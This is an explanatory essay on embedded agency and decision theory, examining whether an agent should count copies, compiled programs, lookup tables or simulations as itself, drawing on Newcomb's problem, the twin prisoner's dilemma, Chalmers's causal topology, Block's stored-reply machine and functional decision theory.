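# Same behaviour or same causal structure: which systems should an agent count as itself?

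## Why does an agent need to find itself in its picture of the world?

In decision theory, an agent is anything that has beliefs, prefers some outcomes to others and chooses its actions accordingly, such as a person, a firm or a chess program. Most theories of rational choice assume that the agent knows which thing in the world it is. Someone choosing between tea and coffee, for example, knows whose hand will reach for the cup. The assumption is less secure when the world may contain other systems that match the agent's choices, such as a copy of it, a simulation of it, or a printed list of what it would do in every situation. The agent must then decide which of these systems to count as itself, and its answer can change both what it should do and what it should believe about where it is.

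### Agents outside the world and agents inside it

People usually picture an agent as something like a person playing a video game. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, call this player Alexei. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. He may be unsure which game he is playing, but he never has to think about himself, because he is not part of the game. The game turns his button presses into pictures, and playing well means finding the presses that lead to the best results. They contrast him with Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world and made of the same stuff. Her choice is one more event in it, and other parts of it may resemble her.

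Much of the formal theory describes agents like Alexei. Its best-known ideal agent is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI considers every environment that a computer could in principle simulate, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) calls AIXI a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes' separation of mind from matter. AIXI's actions depend on what it observes, but nothing in the environment can change its rule for choosing them.

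An agent can affect the world through its thinking as well as its outputs. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, describes an agent facing a box of ten prizes. The agent can take one prize, or it can do a very large computation to crack the box open and take all ten. The box also contains a thermometer, and if the agent gives off too much heat, the box destroys everything inside. The heat comes from the agent's thinking and not from any output it selects. Under a theory in which the agent affects the world only through its outputs, the agent cannot take that heat into account.

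Prediction has the same problem. Ray Solomonoff's ideal predictor, from 1964, starts with every computer program that might be generating its observations. It gives each program a weight that halves with every extra bit of length, then discards the programs whose output conflicts with what it has seen. It can learn any computable environment, but only by being larger than the environment, since it contains every candidate program. Soares showed that the problem remains if the predictor considers only short programs that run for at most *t* steps between observations. Working through them all takes the predictor more than *t* steps, so any world that contains the predictor must also run for more than *t* steps between observations. The predictor has already excluded every such world, so it gives probability zero to its own existence.

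Naturalized induction is the unsolved problem of how an agent can learn about a world that contains it. Soares listed several things a solution would have to supply, beginning with the set of worlds the agent should consider. The natural candidates are worlds in which some physical process carries out the agent's algorithm, but researchers have found it hard to state exactly when a process does that. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) instead describes agents that hold beliefs about whole universes, each of which includes the agent, and so must predict their own actions along with everything else.

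### Bridge hypotheses

An agent inside the world also needs a way to connect physics with its own point of view. A physical theory describes particles and fields, but the agent's evidence comes in another form, such as a patch of blue or a string of digits from a sensor. A bridge hypothesis is a proposed rule linking the physical description to that evidence. The agent can be more or less confident in the rule and revise it as evidence comes in.

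Bensinger's *Building Phenomenological Bridges* explains the idea with an imaginary program, Cai, that sees a sequence of colours and tries to predict the next ones. Cai assumes that it occupies the centre of a three-by-three grid of black, white and grey tiles, and that the colours it sees represent the states of the four tiles next to it. On one hypothesis, black tiles look cyan, white tiles look yellow and grey tiles look magenta. This bridge between tiles and colours is simple, but it requires fairly complicated laws, with many exceptions, for how the tiles change. A second hypothesis is the same except that a grey tile to the north looks cyan. The grid then needs only one law, that neighbouring grey and white tiles swap shades. Both hypotheses fit everything Cai has seen, but they predict different futures.

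Complexity can thus move between the physics and the bridge, and either extreme leads to absurd conclusions. If the bridge can be arbitrarily complex, Bensinger noted, Cai could conclude that the universe is a single apricot, with each atom separately linked to some complex experience. If the bridge has to be as simple as possible, the agent's model of the world becomes a set of objects shaped exactly like its mental states.

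An agent that works only from its own viewpoint can also mistake a contrived hypothesis for a simple one. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (Filan, 2022), Kosoy, an AI theory researcher, gives the example of a robot whose pixels all go black when someone throws a towel over its camera. The robot might then consider the hypothesis that ordinary physics holds until all the pixels are black, when some constant of nature changes. This hypothesis is barely more complicated than ordinary physics when described in terms of pixels, but wildly contrived when described in terms of particles, because it gives one camera a special role in the laws of nature. Kosoy's remedy, infra-Bayesian physicalism, has the agent describe the universe from outside and then search it for places where the agent's source code runs.

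Bensinger pointed out that bridge hypotheses can cover an agent's decisions as well as its perceptions. They can tie decisions to physical events, or identify a decision with a particular state of the agent's hardware. The problem of copies arises here because a rule of the form "my decision is whatever physical event is of kind K" may pick out one event in a given world, several, or none. The number depends on K, which the agent has to specify.

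### Functions, programs and policies

A function is a mapping from inputs to outputs, regardless of how the outputs are computed. Doubling, for example, maps 3 to 6 and 10 to 20. A program is a set of instructions for computing a function. One program might double a number by adding it to itself and another by multiplying it by two, but both compute the same function. A policy is the kind of function that matters for choice. It maps each set of observations an agent might have made to the action the agent then takes. A complete policy for chess would give a move for every position the player could face, including those that never come up.

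Two systems can therefore share a policy without sharing a program. Such systems are input-output equivalent, meaning that they give the same output for every input in some stated range. A third way to compare systems is by their causal structure, meaning which internal parts affect which others, and how.

### Newcomb's problem and the twin prisoner's dilemma

Two puzzles show why these distinctions matter for action. In Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick first published in 1969, an agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take both boxes or only the opaque one. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), a predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already predicted the agent's choice and left. The predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if and only if she expected the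 agent to take only that box.

The twin prisoner's dilemma replaces the predictor with a psychological twin. Each twin must cooperate or defect, in separate rooms and without communicating. Both know that they reason in the same way, from the same considerations. Yudkowsky and Soares gave these payoffs:

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | $1,000,000 each | Agent gets nothing, twin gets $1,001,000 |
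| **Agent defects** | Agent gets $1,001,000, twin gets nothing | $1,000 each |

Causal decision theory ranks actions by what they cause. The agent's choice cannot change what is in the sealed box or what her twin does in the other room, so a causal decision theorist takes both boxes and defects against her twin. Each choice leaves her $1,000 better off than the alternative would, whatever the predictor or the twin has done. Two causal decision theorists who face each other in the twin dilemma get $1,000 each.

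Evidential decision theory ranks actions by how good it would be to learn that one had performed them. Taking one box is strong evidence that the box is full, and cooperating is strong evidence that the twin cooperates too. An evidential decision theorist therefore takes one box and cooperates, and two of them in the twin dilemma get $1,000,000 each.

The evidence need not be anywhere near perfect for the theories to disagree. Let *r* be the probability that the predictor is right, whichever choice the agent makes. The expected winnings are then

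- *r* × $1,000,000 for taking one box;
- (1 − *r*) × $1,000,000 + $1,000 for taking both.

Taking one box has the higher expected payoff whenever the predictor's accuracy, *r*, exceeds 0.5005. At 99% accuracy, one box is worth $990,000 on average and both boxes are worth $11,000. If *r* is instead the probability that the twin does the same as the agent, cooperating has the same expected payoff as taking one box, and defecting has the same expected payoff as taking both. David Lewis argued in 1979 that Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma are essentially the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* explains that each prisoner who cooperates in effect puts $1,000,000 in the other's box, and each who defects gets an extra $1,000. The entry also cites philosophers who think the puzzles differ in important ways.

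Philosophers have debated which answer is right for fifty-seven years without reaching a consensus, according to Neal (2026). In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal argues for taking both boxes in any version that someone could stage today. Yudkowsky and Soares reject both standard theories in favour of functional decision theory, in which an agent chooses the output of a function that other systems may also compute.

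### Which twin is the agent choosing for?

The standard puzzle includes little detail about what the twin is made of or how it works. Demski and Garrabrant described their version with two robots that have had the same experiences and run the same source code. They asked whether one of them should act as though her decision steered both, and observed that the answer depends on where she draws the boundary around herself. Yudkowsky and Soares used a much weaker condition than shared source code to explain why a prediction can be tied to a choice. They compared the agent and the predictor's model of her to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which may differ in design but will agree about 6288 + 1048 if both work properly.

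If the other room holds an exact copy of the agent, the difference between the two conditions doesn't matter. But suppose the agent is a computer program and the other room might hold any of four counterparts. (A counterpart is another system whose output resembles or matches the agent's, and which may or may not count as the agent.) The first is an exact copy, which runs the same instructions on the same kind of machine. The second is a compiled version, in which another program has translated those instructions into a different form and perhaps rearranged them to run faster. The third is a program that a stranger wrote independently, using a different method. The fourth is a lookup table, which stores an answer for each possible input and only reads it out. Assume that all four match the agent's choice on every input that could arise.

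Meulemans and colleagues described two ways in which similar agents come about. The agents may share an origin, like organisms with common genes or AI systems built from the same base model. They may also arrive independently at similar solutions to a similar task, in which case similar behaviour doesn't guarantee that they are similar inside.

Under the function criterion, an agent should count as itself any system that computes the same function. All four counterparts then qualify, including the table, because it doesn't matter how a system gets its answers. Under the structure criterion, the system must also have the same causal structure. The exact copy still qualifies, but the table does not, because reading out a stored answer involves none of the intermediate steps by which the agent reached its own. Whether the compiled version and the stranger's program qualify depends on how finely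 one describes the steps.

"Counting a system as oneself" can mean regarding its action as settled when one settles on one's own (control), or thinking that one might be that system, given everything one has observed (self-location). An argument about which systems an agent should count as itself in one sense does not automatically carry over to the other.

In Neal's treatment of near-perfect prediction, self-location affects what an agent should choose. Neal argued that a predictor could be almost infallible only by simulating the participant's thoughts. If experience depends on the role that mental states play and not on what they are made of, as functionalists hold, the simulation would have experiences just like the participant's. The chooser then cannot tell which of the two she is. Suppose she gives each possibility a probability of one half and wants the real participant to end up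 rich. If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real box. If she is the participant, taking one box costs $1,000. The expected gain is $500,000 and the expected loss is $500, so even a causal decision theorist should take one box if she is unsure which system she is, as Neal concluded.

An agent can ask what its choice controls without doubting which system it is. Yudkowsky and Soares allowed that the predictor might work from notes on scratch paper. Someone choosing between the boxes need not wonder whether she is a sheet of notes, yet Yudkowsky and Soares held that an accurate prediction still depends on her choice. Conversely, if the twins are in two rooms that look exactly alike, each may be unsure which room she is in, while a causal decision theorist insists that each controls only one pair of hands. An agent could use one criterion for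 what it controls and another for which system it might be. It could cooperate with a lookup table because the table's answer always matches its own, while remaining certain that it is not the table.

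## How can two systems behave identically and differ inside?

Suppose an agent receives three yes/no signals, and its policy is to cooperate if most of them are yes and defect otherwise. For each of the eight possible combinations of signals, the following three systems all choose the same action.

The counter is a program that keeps a running total, starting at zero. It reads the signals one by one, adds one for each yes, and cooperates if the final total is at least two. Its causal structure is a chain in which each new total depends on the previous total and the latest signal, and the action depends on the final total.

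The formula is a compiled version of the counter. The compiler has reduced the program to a fixed logical expression that is true whenever some pair of signals are both yes:

(first AND second) OR (first AND third) OR (second AND third)

The circuit for the formula has three gates, one for each pair of signals. A gate switches on when both of its signals are yes, and the system cooperates if any gate is on. The gates operate in parallel without affecting one another, and no part of the circuit stores a total.

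The table stores an action for each combination:

| First signal | Second signal | Third signal | Stored action |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | cooperate |
| yes | yes | no | cooperate |
| yes | no | yes | cooperate |
| no | yes | yes | cooperate |
| yes | no | no | defect |
| no | yes | no | defect |
| no | no | yes | defect |
| no | no | no | defect |

The three signals jointly select a row, and the system reads out the action stored there.

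The differences show up when someone interferes with the systems while they run. If the signals are yes, no and no, the counter's total is 1 after the second signal, and it defects. If someone changes that total to 2 before the third signal, it cooperates. The table has no total to change. Someone could overwrite its stored action for yes, no, no, but that would affect only one combination. Adding one to the counter's total after the second signal changes its action for every combination with exactly one yes, and matching that effect in the table would mean rewriting three rows. Setting the counter's total to 1 after the second signal makes the counter's action depend only on the third signal, and no way of forcing the formula's gates on or off has the same effect.

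### Grades of sameness

The table below lists the degrees to which two systems can match, from weakest to strongest. Each example reaches its own degree but not the next.

| Grade | What has to match | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same output on this input | The action on one occasion | The counter and a machine that always cooperates, when all three signals are yes |
| Same output on all inputs | The action for every input in a stated range | The counter and the eight-row table |
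| Matching internal steps | Also the sequence of intermediate states for every input | The counter and a table that displays stored totals before it acts |
| Matching causal structure | Also which parts affect which others, and how | The counter and the same method written in another programming language |
| Same code | Also the instructions themselves | The counter and an exact copy |

The table that displays stored totals shows that two systems can go through the same steps without having the same causal structure. Each of its rows contains the totals the counter would have gone through and the action. For yes, no, no, the table displays 0, 1, 1, 1 and then defects. Its steps match the counter's for all eight combinations, but changing a displayed number halfway does not affect the later numbers or the action, because they all come directly from the row.

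The function criterion requires the same output on all inputs, and the structure criterion requires matching causal structure. Identical code guarantees matching causal structure only if the compiler and the machine are also the same. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) point out in *When are two algorithms the same?* that a C compiler, for example, can choose the order in which the program evaluates the parts of an expression. Rescorla notes in *A Theory of Computational Implementation* that a "memory location" in a program may correspond to one fixed place in the hardware, or to a virtual location whose physical place changes as the machine runs. Rescorla thinks that most ways of specifying a computation leave this open.

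### Defining causal structure

Chalmers (2012), in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, calls a system's causal structure its causal topology. This topology leaves out what the parts are made of and how the connections between them work. Moving or stretching a system preserves its causal topology, and so does replacing a neuron with a silicon chip that does the same local job. A system has a causal topology at several levels of detail, and for minds Chalmers takes the relevant level to be one fine enough to determine how behaviour comes about.

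An exact definition has to specify when a physical system has a given pattern. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, developed one in response to Hilary Putnam's argument that any ordinary object carries out any computation. The simplest candidate uses a finite-state automaton, which is a list of states with a rule that gives the next state and the output for each state and input. A physical system implements the automaton if we can match its physical states to the listed ones so that each state and input reliably causes the right next state and output, even for transitions that never occur.

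By this definition, a lookup table can implement the counter. Suppose the signals arrive one at a time, and the table system stores them until it has all three. We can label the record "yes" with the counter's state "one signal read, total 1", and label both "yes, no" and "no, yes" with "two signals read, total 1". If we label all the records this way, each new signal takes the system to a record labelled with the counter's next state.

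Chalmers gives a more extreme example. One automaton outputs zero whatever number it receives. Another exhaustively tests whether the number is prime, then outputs zero either way. Most simple systems that implement the first automaton seem not to implement the second. But a system that implements the first will also satisfy the definition for implementing the second if it keeps a record of its inputs and has a dial that stays wherever someone sets it. The record stands in for the states that the inputs lead to, and the dial supplies any others.

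The definition is too weak because each state is a single label with no parts. Chalmers therefore introduced the combinatorial-state automaton, in which a state is a list of values, [S₁, S₂, …, Sₙ], one for each part of the system. The rule determines each part's next value from the input and the current values of all the parts. To implement the automaton, a system must have a separate physical region for each part and follow the rule for every combination of values.

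The counter's state has two parts, the number of signals read and the total number of yeses, and each can have its own memory cell. The rule also covers combinations that don't occur in normal use. If someone sets the total to 2 when the counter has read only one signal, another yes must raise the total to 3. The table system fails this test because both numbers depend on the same stored record, so they have no separate regions. A record of one signal also couldn't contain two yeses.

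Chalmers acknowledged two gaps in the account. First, it counts some systems as running the computation when they don't seem to. In these systems, every part records the past values of all the parts. They could not exist in practice, because one with three parts would triple in size at every step and be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger after 100 steps. Second, the account may exclude some systems that should qualify, such as computers with virtual memory, which don't keep a value in a fixed region.

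Brown (2012), in *Combinatorial-state automata and models of computation*, objects that these automata do not represent algorithms clearly and can perform any computation in a single step. This matters for the structure criterion because a combinatorial-state automaton could take in all three signals and produce the action in one step, and a description at that level would fit the counter and the table equally well. Chalmers accepted that the division into steps is partly arbitrary but thought little depended on it. However, that division may entirely determine whether an agent should count a table as itself.

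On Rescorla's rival account, a system implements a computational model if the model accurately describes it. What the states are can therefore matter, as well as how they affect one another. Rescorla's example is an automaton that models an elevator with four states, such as "door open, first floor". Only something that has a door and travels between two floors implements it on this account. On Chalmers's account, an electronic circuit with four suitably related states could also implement it.

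### What compilers preserve

Compilers and programmers often change how a program works while keeping its outputs the same. Replacing the counter with the formula is a drastic case because it removes the totals. Three other changes are more common and have different effects.

Inlining replaces a call to a subroutine (a reusable piece of program) with the subroutine's own instructions. If the counter calls an "add one for a yes" routine three times, the inlined version contains three copies of its instructions in a row. Both versions produce the same totals, and changing a total partway through the count has the same effect in both. Inlining therefore preserves the causal structure at the level of the totals. At a finer level it doesn't, because a fault in the shared routine would spoil all three additions, while a fault in one of the copies would spoil only one.

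Precomputing constants means doing part of the work in advance. The counter might calculate its threshold by halving the number of signals and rounding up, which always gives 2. The compiler can do this once and write 2 into the program. The outputs and totals stay the same, but the full sequence of internal steps no longer matches, because the program skips the steps that calculated the threshold. If the compiler ran the counter on all eight combinations in advance and kept only the answers, the result would be the table.

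A counter with a cache stores each result for later use. The first time it receives yes, no, no, it counts the yeses and stores "defect". The next time, it reads out the stored answer. It gives the same output as the original counter on every input, but whether its internal steps match depends on which inputs it has already received. Once all eight combinations have come up, it never counts again, although it still contains the instructions for counting.

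### The search for a definition of "same algorithm"

People usually think of an algorithm as more abstract than a program and more specific than a function. Two programs in different languages can express the same algorithm, and two programs that both sort a list can use different ones. The logician Richard Shore asked for a precise definition that captures this idea, but Blass and colleagues argue that none exists.

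Competent people could disagree about whether two procedures are the same algorithm. Euclid's algorithm, for example, finds the largest number that divides two others exactly. The usual modern version repeatedly divides and keeps the remainder. For 48 and 18, the remainders are 12, 6 and 0, so the answer is 6. Euclid's own version was closer to repeated subtraction, which turns 48 and 18 into 30 and 18, then 12 and 18, then 12 and 6, and finally 6 and 6. A third version uses the distance to the nearest multiple of the smaller number. The nearest multiple of 18 to 48 is 54, which is 6 away, so the first step gives 6. The intermediate steps differ, but people call all three the Euclidean algorithm.

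Blass and colleagues give a precise form of the "matching internal steps" grade. They call two algorithms behaviourally equivalent if they have the same possible states, the same starting states and the same rule for moving between states. This is too strict to capture the ordinary idea of two algorithms being the same, since it counts the versions of Euclid's algorithm as different.

Whether two programs count as the same algorithm can also depend on what someone wants to do with them. Blass and colleagues describe two ways of feeding one program's output into another. One stores the whole intermediate text, while the other recomputes each character whenever the second program needs it, which takes longer but uses less memory. Someone with strict limits on time or memory should treat these as different algorithms, but someone with plenty of both might consider the difference unimportant.

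A further problem is that a series of small changes can turn one method into another. Blass and colleagues imagine a tree of 63 yes/no questions in which answering six leads to one of 64 results. One program works through the tree one question at a time. Another looks up all 63 answers at once and finds the result in a table with 2⁶³ entries. Intermediate programs look up the first *k* answers, use a table with 2ᵏ entries to get partway through the tree, and then continue one question at a time. Increasing *k* by one seems minor, but increasing it from 1 to 63 turns a step-by-step search into a table lookup.

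The three-signal example also has an intermediate case, a program that looks up the total for the first two signals in a four-row table and then adds the third. An agent that thinks no small change can stop a system from being itself will eventually have to count the full table as itself. An agent that uses the structure criterion must either set a cutoff in the series or accept that systems can share its structure to different degrees.

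In *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm*, Yanofsky tries to define algorithms as groups of programs that are essentially the same. He describes many possible ways to group programs. At one extreme, every program is its own algorithm, and at the other, all programs that perform the same operation are the same algorithm. He calls the choice of grouping subjective.

Doubrovinski (2025), in *A metric on programs computing the same function*, defines a distance between such programs, replacing the yes-or-no question of whether they are the same. Turning one program into the other takes one or more rewriting rules, and the distance depends on how complicated the most complicated rule needs to be. Each rule must preserve the function of every program it can be applied to. Doubrovinski proved that programs for the same function can be arbitrarily far apart. Replacing a subroutine with an equivalent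 one moves the whole program by at most the distance between the two subroutines, plus a fixed amount.

This measure doesn't settle whether a table shares the counter's structure. The distance depends only on the most complicated rule used, so a long series of simple rewrites never adds up to a large distance. If simple, generally safe rules can turn the question-by-question program into the table, step by step, the two programs count as close even though they work very differently.

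The lack of an all-purpose definition of sameness doesn't rule out either criterion. Blass and colleagues expect any useful notion to serve a particular purpose, and an agent's purpose here is to work out which systems' actions to treat as its own, or which systems it might be.

### Block's stored-reply machine

The best-known argument that internal differences matter is in the philosopher Block's 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, which uses a very large table to attack the idea that intelligence is just the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever someone says. This idea comes from the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

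Block's imaginary machine can pass an hour-long test of this kind. Its programmers list every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one party's replies are all sensible. They might base the replies on a particular person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. When the judge replies, the machine searches for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on. Another version stores the conversations as a branching tree, with one reply to each thing the judge might say.

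The machine would respond sensibly to anything, but Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster". If it made a clever pun, that would be because one of the programmers had thought of the pun for that exact conversation. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the information processing that produces it.

That conclusion doesn't require all intelligent beings to work in the same way. Block imagined Martians who behave like humans but have very different psychological mechanisms, and thought it would be chauvinistic to deny that they are intelligent. His argument excludes one kind of processing without saying which kinds are enough for intelligence. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, rejects his argument and holds that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes, shows that it lacks intelligence.

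Even if Block is right, his argument leaves open which systems an agent should count as itself. The Martians could be intelligent without sharing a human's causal structure. And an agent could agree that a table isn't intelligent but still think its own choice settles what the table does.

Simulations are harder to classify than lookup tables. Block also considered a robot that works out what a particular person would do from a description of that person's psychology. He doubted that it would be thinking, partly because the causal relations among its states might not mirror those among the person's mental states. Chalmers argues that a computer simulation can have the same causal topology as the original if it is built in the right way. The structure criterion would therefore include some accurate simulations and exclude others.

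### How large a table has to be

One objection to Block's machine is that it would be impossibly large. Block considered an estimate of 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations in a test about 100 sentences long. He replied that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he was attacking a view about what intelligence is. An agent deciding what to expect in the world has more reason to care about the machine's size than Block did.

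A complete table for *n* yes/no signals needs 2ⁿ rows, so each extra signal doubles it. If an agent makes one of two possible observations at each of 20 steps and acts after each one, the table needs a row for every possible history:

2 + 4 + 8 + … + 2²⁰ = 2²¹ − 2 = 2,097,150

An ordinary computer could easily store that many rows, but a complete table for a single 256-bit input needs 2²⁵⁶ rows, or about 10⁷⁷. A counter that cooperates when most of the 256 signals are yes needs only nine bits to hold its total.

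A table can be much smaller if it doesn't have to cover every input. One with a thousand rows could match the agent on a thousand 256-bit inputs. It is input-output equivalent to the agent only if the stated range of inputs is limited to those thousand.

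## What does functional decision theory say a choice controls?

A causal decision theorist deliberates by supposing that her body does one thing or another. Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theorist instead regards her deciding as computing a fixed mathematical function, and supposes that the function gives one output or another. Her choice can then make a difference to any system that depends on the same function, even one she cannot affect physically. It is hard to tell from their paper whether a lookup table is such a system, because they describe what the agent chooses in several ways that don't quite match.

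### The steps and the formula

The agent starts with a model of the world made up of variables and arrows. Each variable stands for something she may be unsure of, such as whether the opaque box is full. An arrow from one variable to another means that the second depends on the first. Causal decision theorists can use the same kind of model, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. To suppose an action, they set its variable directly, recalculate everything that depends on it, and leave the rest unchanged. Pearl calls this operation "do".

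A functional decision theorist's model also has variables for the outputs of mathematical functions. One might stand for 6288 + 1048, with nearly all its probability on 7336. Another stands for the output of her own decision function. She decides in four steps:

1. She finds the variable for what her decision function outputs, given her beliefs and what she has observed.
2. She sets that variable to one of the available actions and recalculates everything that depends on it.
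3. She works out how good the resulting world would be on average, then does the same for each other action.
4. She takes the action that gave the best result.

Yudkowsky and Soares wrote this as

FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = the action *a* that maximises E[*V* | do(FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = *a*)]

Here *P* is the agent's probabilities, *G* is the pattern of arrows, *x* is what she has observed, *V* is the value of the outcome, and E is the average over everything she is unsure of. The formula isn't circular, even though FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) appears on both sides, because on the right it only names a variable in her model, which she can set without yet knowing its true value.

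A causal decision theorist instead maximises E[*V* | do(Act = *a*), Obs = *x*]. She sets the variable for her physical action rather than the one for her function's output. She also conditions on *x*, which rules out every possibility in which she would have observed something else. The functional decision theorist uses *x* only to pick which variable to set, so she can still consider worlds in which she never sees *x*.

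In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the functional decision theorist's model has arrows from her decision function to both her own action and her twin's. If she sets the function's output to "cooperate", both cooperate and she gets $1,000,000. If she sets it to "defect", both defect and she gets $1,000. She therefore cooperates. The causal decision theorist sets only her own action, which leaves her twin's unchanged, so she defects.

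The disagreement comes entirely from the arrow between the decision function and the twin's action. Without that arrow, the functional decision theorist would defect too. If the other room holds a lookup table, the formula can't be applied until someone decides whether to draw the arrow.

### Subjunctive dependence

Yudkowsky and Soares call the relation behind such arrows subjunctive dependence. By their definition, when two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both subjunctively depends on that function. Ordinary causal dependence is a special case. For example, a scribe who writes down whatever a calculator displays would have written something different if the display had been different.

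Subjunctive dependence doesn't require a causal link, or even a common cause. Any two calculators on Earth probably share some historical causes, but a calculator built on the far side of the universe, by aliens who discovered arithmetic independently, would still give the same answers as one on Earth.

Under functional decision theory, a choice does not control everything that is correlated with it. Suppose the calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink. If the scribe had bought a green one, the one in Tokyo would still be pink. Evidential decision theory, by contrast, takes account of every correlation between an action and the world. In a standard example, a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. An evidential decision theorist may refuse to smoke because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. A functional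 decision theorist smokes, because whether she has the lesion does not depend on her decision function.

The definition and the pink calculators example can lead to different conclusions about a table. Suppose someone fills in the eight-row table for three yes/no signals by tossing a coin for each row. The table has a 1 in 256 chance of matching the counter, the program that keeps a running total and cooperates if most signals are yes. If it matches, it meets the definition because it computes the same function. But the match is an accident, like the calculators' shared colour, because the coins would have landed the same way if someone had built the counter to follow a different rule. If a programmer instead fills in the table by running the counter, the table meets the definition and the match is not an accident.

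### Same function or same reasoning?

The calculator example is the best evidence that Yudkowsky and Soares intended the function criterion, at least for what an agent controls. The two calculators "may differ in design", so one could add digit by digit while the other reads sums from a stored table.

They go further in discussing Newcomb's problem, where they grant that the predictor does not literally implement the agent's decision function. She only has an accurate representation of it, but her prediction still depends on the agent's choice. An arrow can therefore lead to a system that is not itself an agent making that decision.

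Other passages suggest that a choice controls something more specific than a function. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the prisoner's dilemma, the twins reason "using the same considerations", and the agent who cooperates asks how "this very course of reasoning" should conclude. A lookup table could compute the same function without following any course of reasoning. Yudkowsky and Soares also describe a decision function as a collection of rules and methods for getting from beliefs and goals to an action, which describes a program rather than a function.

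The passages about reasoning are weaker evidence than the definition. They describe an example in which the twins share their reasoning, so they show only that shared reasoning is enough for dependence, not that dependence requires it. However, the two authors also describe a decision function as rules and methods, so they did not always use "function" in its strict sense.

The formula raises another difficulty because it takes three inputs: the agent's probabilities, her pattern of arrows and her observations. A system that computed it for all possible inputs could choose on behalf of agents with any beliefs and goals. A lookup table that takes in only observations can't do that. But once the probabilities and arrows are fixed, only a policy remains, and a table can match it exactly. Whether the table computes "the same function" therefore depends on which of the three count as inputs. In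 the version of the theory that Yudkowsky and Soares prefer, which they mention only in footnotes, the agent chooses a whole policy instead of a single action.

In another footnote, they say that they refer to a shared logical object only to simplify the exposition, and that they take no position on what computations are. They also assume that the agent already has the right arrows. Pearl showed how to discover causal arrows by observation and experiment, but nobody has done the same for the other kinds of subjunctive dependence, and they call this perhaps the theory's largest open problem. The philosopher William MacAskill has used the example of two calculators with reversed signs to question whether there is always a fact about which function a system computes.

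### What earlier and later versions treat as the choice

Functional decision theory grew out of two proposals from 2009 and 2010. *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai, 2009) introduced what became known as updateless decision theory. Dai asks the reader to imagine being the decision algorithm of an AI. The algorithm can access its own source code, S, and a string, X, that contains all its memories and sensory data. It chooses the output of S on X.

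Dai then separates the computational consequences of a choice, which are its effects on programs that run S as a subroutine, from the logical consequences. These also cover programs that run a different subroutine, S′, whose output is logically related to that of S. S′ might always give the same output as S, match it on only some inputs, or return only the first bit of S's output. Dai therefore identifies the choice by its program but counts its effects on any system with a logically related output, however that system works inside.

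Dai's first example shows how weak the relation can be. A predictor tosses a coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100, which is all she has. On tails, it pays her $10,000 if it predicts that she would have paid on heads. With a perfect predictor, an agent who would pay ends up with either nothing or $10,100, an average of $5,050, while one who would refuse always keeps her $100. The agent has to examine the predictor's code and estimate how strongly its prediction depends on her output. She should pay if doing so raises the chance that it predicts payment by more than one percentage point, so the predictor need not be a copy of her or even very accurate.

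Yudkowsky was developing timeless decision theory at about the same time. His *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009) summarises it in one sentence, saying that an agent should choose as though it controls "the logical output of the abstract computation you implement" everywhere that computation runs, including in simulations. His fuller account, *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010), explains why a model needs a variable for such an output.

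Suppose two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, are about to multiply 678 by 987. Someone has inspected every part of both machines and has heard that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168, which she thinks are equally likely. If her model contained only physical facts, all of which she already knows, the two displays would be independent in it, and she would give a probability of one quarter to both showing 669,186. The probability should be one half, because the displays will agree. Yudkowsky therefore added a variable for the result of the multiplication, with arrows to both displays. He meant the variable to represent uncertainty about what follows logically from known facts, not an abstract object that acts on machines.

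In timeless decision theory, the agent's own decision is the output of a computation of this kind. Yudkowsky allowed that the predictor in Newcomb's problem might run a different computation from the agent's. A single variable can still stand for both if the agent's taking one box implies that the predictor's computation gives "one box", and likewise for two boxes. This is the clearest support for judging by outputs in any of the four versions. The condition is weaker than the function criterion in one respect, since it concerns only the decision at hand and not a range of inputs. But one output must imply the other, so a chance match would not be enough.

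In an online discussion of the economist Robin Hanson's question *What program are you* (2009), one contributor pointed out that an agent who regarded the laws of physics as her program would choose as if she controlled every physical object. She would choose as if she controlled only herself if she regarded every distinct physical state as a different program. Yudkowsky replied that "this computation" in his formula refers to the formula itself, not the agent's whole brain. The agent then uses ordinary mathematical reasoning to work out what the formula's output implies about other systems, just as mathematicians knew that the Taniyama conjecture implied Fermat's Last Theorem before they knew whether the conjecture was true.

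On this view, an agent doesn't need to sort systems into those that are the same computation as her and those that aren't. But in a prisoner's dilemma between two different programs, she still has to work out what her own output implies about her opponent's. Yudkowsky argued that an onlooker who learned one player's output would face the same problem, so it belongs to a general theory of logical inference, which he acknowledged nobody had.

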